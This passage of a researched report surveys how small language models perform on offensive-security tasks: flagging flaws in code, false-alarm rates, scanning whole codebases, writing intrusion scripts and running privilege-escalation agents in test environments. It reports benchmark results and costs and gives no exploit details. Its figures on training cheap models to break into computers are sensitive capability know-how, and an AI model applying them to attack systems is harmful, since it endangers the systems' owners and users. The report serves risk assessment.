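Fort also asked seven of the models how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw. All of them gave a broadly sensible outline, but none found the method Mythos used to overcome the main practical obstacle. The outline from gpt-oss-20b received the lowest grade and referred to functions that don't exist. Fort didn't test whether any of the outlines would work.

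Models trained for the task provide better evidence of what small models can do. *VulnLLM-R* (2025) describes a seven-billion-parameter model that checks whether a piece of code contains a flaw. It outperformed OpenAI's o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the two much larger models used as its teachers. It also outperformed the leading models on Java programs, although its specialised training included no Java.

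Even smaller models can help narrow the search for a known flaw. In July 2026, Cisco released two models called Antares, with 350 million and 1 billion parameters. Help Net Security's *Cisco’s open-weight Antares models make vulnerability localization cheaper* (2026) reports that a three-billion-parameter version was coming. Given a description of a known flaw and a set of source files, Antares picks out the files most likely to contain it. According to gmagazine, the one-billion-parameter version scored 0.209 on Cisco's own 500-task test, compared with 0.229 for GPT-5.5 and 0.186 for an open model with 753 billion parameters. A perfect score is 1, so all three missed most of the right files or picked many wrong ones. Because Antares is given a description of the flaw, its scores don't show that it could discover a new one.

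Small models without specialised training do badly at spotting security flaws in code. In *DefenderBench*, models had to classify each of 500 C functions as vulnerable or not. Phi-3.5-mini scored 45.0 and Llama 3.2 3B scored 46.6, both below the 50.0 for random answers. Large models also struggled, and the best scored 58.2. The same models might do better if given more of the surrounding program, since a single function often doesn't show whether a dangerous input can reach it.

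### Telling real flaws from false alarms

Detection scores mean little without a count of false alarms, because a model that flags every file will find every flaw. Suppose a program has 10,000 files, ten of which contain a flaw. A model that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other files produces nine real findings and about 500 false ones. Someone has to check them all, which an attacker with little expertise may be unable to do.

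After Fort published his results, a reader, Chase Brower, pointed out that gpt-oss-20b still reported a flaw in the FreeBSD function after the developers had corrected it. Fort then gave several models the corrected code three times each. Gpt-oss-20b and two far larger models flagged it as faulty every time.

An older test by Fort used a short program that looks vulnerable but isn't, because it discards the user's input before it can do harm. gpt-oss-20b judged the program correctly, but gpt-oss-120b and many leading commercial models of the time did not. The table combines these results with the OpenBSD grades. Every model in the table found the original FreeBSD flaw.

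| Model | Total parameters | Corrected FreeBSD code judged safe | Harmless lookalike judged safe | OpenBSD grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | about 20 billion | 0 of 3 | yes | C |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 0 of 1 | no | B+ |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 billion | 2 of 3 | 3 of 4 | F |
| gpt-oss-120b | about 120 billion | 3 of 3 | no | A+ |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 0 of 3 | 4 of 4 | B− |
| Kimi K2 | about 1 trillion | 0 of 3 | yes | A− |
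| Codestral 2508 | undisclosed | 1 of 3 | no | D |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | undisclosed | not tested | no | C+ |

Fort concludes from such results that security ability is "jagged", meaning it doesn't rise smoothly with model size. The table fits that description, but each column covers a single piece of code, and some models were tested on it only once. With so few examples, chance alone would change the rankings considerably.

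Larger studies also find that leading models, like small ones, raise false alarms. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports that four of six leading models caught at least 95% of the flawed C functions in its test, but at most 58% of their alarms were correct. The models seem to react to programming patterns that often accompany flaws, whether or not a flaw is present.

Small models given specialised training can also learn to rely on surface features of code. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) describes training models of about seven billion parameters to detect flaws, then testing them on altered versions of the code. Models trained to give only a verdict lost 4 to 7 points, which suggests that they had partly learned surface features. Models trained to reason first mostly lost about 1 point or less, but they missed more of the real flaws to begin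 with. A small specialised model with a high detection score, such as VulnLLM-R, may therefore score lower on code that looks different from its training examples.

### Searching a whole codebase

Critics of Fort's first tests objected that he had done the hardest part for the models. An operating system has millions of lines of code, and Fort gave them the relevant few dozen, often with a hint about what kind of error to consider. Fort acknowledges this and describes the results as an upper limit on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous search.

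Semgrep, which makes code-scanning products, gave models less help. It told several open and commercial models to look for vulnerabilities in the files that contained the two flaws. None found either flaw, and most still failed when Semgrep pointed them to the right function.

AISLE responded with a program that splits a codebase into files and has a cheap model examine each one, then review its own findings several times. In *System Over Model*, Fort reports testing it on the complete 1,653-line FreeBSD file. Gpt-oss-20b found the flaw in two of three runs and did not flag the fixed version in any of the three. Qwen3 32B found the flaw only once, and gpt-oss-120b made no mistakes.

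AISLE then ran the program on the entire FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, using GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time. Hundreds of findings passed the model's own review, many of them wrong. Fort's team checked the 30 to 40 that the program rated highest, with help from AI coding assistants. Several were real, and a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one. Another, a memory error that had apparently gone unnoticed for about 26 years, was still under investigation when Fort wrote. AISLE's scans and tests that weekend cost less than $100 in total.

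These results show that a weak model can find real flaws without anyone telling it where to look. But the contrast with Semgrep's failures suggests that much of the ability came from the program around the model, which included AISLE's instructions for particular types of error. AISLE has published that program, so other people can now use the same expertise, though they would still need to sort the real findings from the false ones. The program worked reliably on only a handful of 15 flaws that AISLE had previously found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

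AISLE didn't run the scan on a phone-sized model either. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the size of GPT-5.4-nano, and the smallest open model in the follow-up was again gpt-oss-20b.

### Writing short programs

Very small models come closest to full marks when writing short programs. Hortea, Romano and colleagues (2026), in *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models*, tested seven models with 20 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They asked for two short scripts that an intruder might want after breaking into a computer. One only lists files, which is a beginner's programming exercise.

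The best model, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, had a success rate of 100% on both tasks in Python. In Lua, a less common language, it reached 100% on one and 99.2% on the other. These figures come from the most favourable set-up and count a task as solved if any of five attempts works, so a single attempt would succeed less often. Hortea and colleagues found that results didn't rise steadily with model size. They also found that task formulation affected results more than prompting techniques did, so part of the success is due to the people who worked out how to state the problem.

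All the models performed differently in Python and Lua, and the differences were statistically significant. The logic of a short script is the same in both languages, so the differences probably reflect how much of each language was in the models' training data.

A 1.5-billion-parameter model that can write a 20-line script doesn't help an attacker much, because such scripts are easy to find or write. The study matters more for defenders, because a model small enough to travel inside malicious software could write new code on each computer it reached, making the software harder to recognise. Hortea and colleagues think current models still need too much computing power for this to become widespread.

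### Carrying out a long operation

In a long operation, a model has to decide what to do, read the result, notice when something has gone wrong and change its plan. *Pen-Strategist* (2026) tested only the first, by asking models to choose the next step in an authorised security test. Llama 3.1 8B was right 51% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 63%. The chance of getting five such choices right in a row would be about 3% for Llama and 10% for Claude, a larger relative gap.

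Small models fall much further behind when they have to act on their choices. One exercise in *DefenderBench* simulates a network of 12 computers and scores a model by the share it takes over. Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-3.5-mini both scored 8.3%, or one computer in 12, because they generally failed to take over any computer beyond the one they started on. Choosing actions at random scored 19.4%.

| Model | Knowledge questions | Share of the network taken over |
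|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50.6 | 8.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.4 | 9.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 71.0 | 8.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6 | 23.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.6 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 72.0 | 62.5% |

Phi-3.5-mini scored about as well as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B on multiple-choice questions, yet it made no progress in an exercise that one of those two models finished every time. Such scores are evidently a very poor guide to whether a model can carry out an operation.

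*Tiny Enough to Break In* (You, Adavelly and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an eight-billion-parameter model, running on ordinary hardware, tried to break into a practice computer deliberately built with security flaws. Across three runs, the model completed 6 of 55 tasks, or 10.9%. It succeeded at the same two tasks in every run, where the next step was obvious from the information it had received. It failed whenever it had to work out a step for itself, often by repeating a command that hadn't worked.

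The model may have contributed even less than that. A separate program had already ranked the targets, and You and colleagues didn't test whether that program could have completed the two tasks alone. Guides to this practice computer have also been online for years, so the model may have memorized them during training.

You et al. argue that a success rate of one in ten is still worrying because rerunning a local model costs almost nothing. But repetition helps only if the failures are random, and these were not. A hundred runs against the same computer would probably yield the same two successes. An attacker who instead ran the model against a hundred different computers would catch the ones with equally obvious flaws, but simpler automated tools can already find those flaws.

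The most informative results come from two studies at the Vienna University of Technology that used the same 12 exercises. In each exercise, a model starts with a limited account on a Linux computer and tries to gain full control. In *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents*, Probst, Happe and Cito (2026) gave each model three attempts at every exercise. They also tested the models with a one-line hint about where to look, and with software that supplied reference material and made the model assess each result. The table shows how many of the 12 exercises each model solved at least once.

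| Model | No help | Hint only | Software only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 8 | – | – |

With both kinds of help, the small models solved as many exercises as GPT-4o did with the hint alone. Probst and colleagues conclude that small models have more trouble finding a weakness than exploiting it. That explains why the hint helped so much once the software was in place, but it doesn't explain every failure. In 7 of the 12 exercises, the small models came across the weakness and then ignored it or couldn't exploit it.

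The other Vienna study, *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (Normann, Happe and colleagues, 2026), shows that training can replace most of this help. The researchers trained a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters on exercises of the same general kind as the 12 test exercises, but kept the details of those 12 out of the training data. They then ran each model ten times on every test exercise and counted how often it succeeded within 20 rounds of action.

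| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 30.8% at best |
| Qwen3 4B | 40.8% |
| Qwen3 14B, with reasoning | 51.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 80.8% |
| Qwen3 4B after specialised training | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% |

These figures are averages over single attempts, a stricter measure than the one Probst and colleagues used. The untrained Qwen3 4B probably beat the larger Qwen3 8B because it was released later. The untrained 4B's score also depended heavily on the wording of its instructions, falling from 42% to 22% with the shortest version, while the trained model's score hardly changed.

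A phone-sized model can be trained to carry out a short operation with several steps almost as reliably as a leading model. Normann and colleagues estimate that the training cost $121. Their result depends on having a program that can immediately check whether the model has gained control. The exercises also took place on isolated computers, each with one planted weakness and nobody defending it.

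### The open-weight lag

Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones in cybersecurity can make small models sound more capable than they are. In mid-2026, AISI found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The lag was four months on 70 short tasks, where the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, and close to seven months on long simulated intrusions.

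Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI based its October figure of six to seven months on the newer GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's index combines about fifteen tests, which it says mostly measure how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Lyptus Research estimates 5.7 months, according to The Decoder. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agrees that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model in this field when it came out, but stresses that it was significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

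All these estimates concern models that run on servers and have hundreds of times as many parameters as a phone-sized one. They are far more capable than any model in the studies of small models. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

There seems to be no comparable estimate for phone-sized models, and the available results suggest that no single number would describe them. A specialised one-billion-parameter model scores close to GPT-5.5 on Cisco's file-finding test, but a general-purpose four-billion-parameter model did worse than chance in a simulated network that Llama 3.3 70B took over completely.

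### Skill, facts and planning

Writing short programs and spotting flaws in supplied code depend mainly on skill. VulnLLM-R and the best of Hortea and colleagues' models show that small models can learn both, and the user supplies any information the model needs about the particular program. Phone-sized models are likely to improve fastest at these tasks because developers can check the answers automatically and train on the results.

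Knowledge questions depend on stored facts, but most of these facts are common enough for a small model to learn, and a sufficiently capable one can look up many of the others. When Zhang and colleagues gave models the web page behind each of 100 threat questions, Llama 3.2 3B's score rose by 27 points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 22. Llama 3.2 1B did substantially worse with the pages than without them, apparently because they were too long for it to handle.

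Telling real flaws from false alarms takes both skill and information about the rest of the program. When models wrongly flagged the corrected FreeBSD code as vulnerable, their output usually cited a value that could supposedly be negative, which a definition elsewhere in the code rules out. gpt-oss-20b stopped making this mistake in AISLE's later scanner, which let it search the other files. The scanner also had the model review its findings several times, so the search may not fully explain the improvement.

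Long operations depend most on sustained planning, and especially on recovering from mistakes. Of the additions Probst and colleagues tested, making the model assess each result helped Llama 3.1 8B most. Together with the hint, it raised the number of exercises solved from two to six. Adding reference material brought the total to seven. With only 12 exercises, a difference of one could easily be chance, but an increase from two to six is less likely to be.

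A small model's stored knowledge still limits what it can exploit when a weakness is unfamiliar. Normann and colleagues left one type of weakness out of their training, and their model solved the exercise that tested it in only 2 of 10 attempts. In the other eight, its only failures on the benchmark, it recognised the weakness but couldn't exploit it fully. Gemma 4 31B solved the exercise in all 10 attempts without any special training, which Normann and colleagues take as a sign that the smaller model lacked the necessary background knowledge. Reference material might have supplied that knowledge, but they didn't test this.

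It is also unclear how long a plan a trained small model can carry out. The Linux exercises allow 20 rounds on one computer. The simulated intrusion in which GLM-5.2 stalled after 11 of 32 steps spans about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the technical ability for the next step or had lost track of a long plan. Nobody appears to have published a result for a phone-sized model on an exercise of that length.
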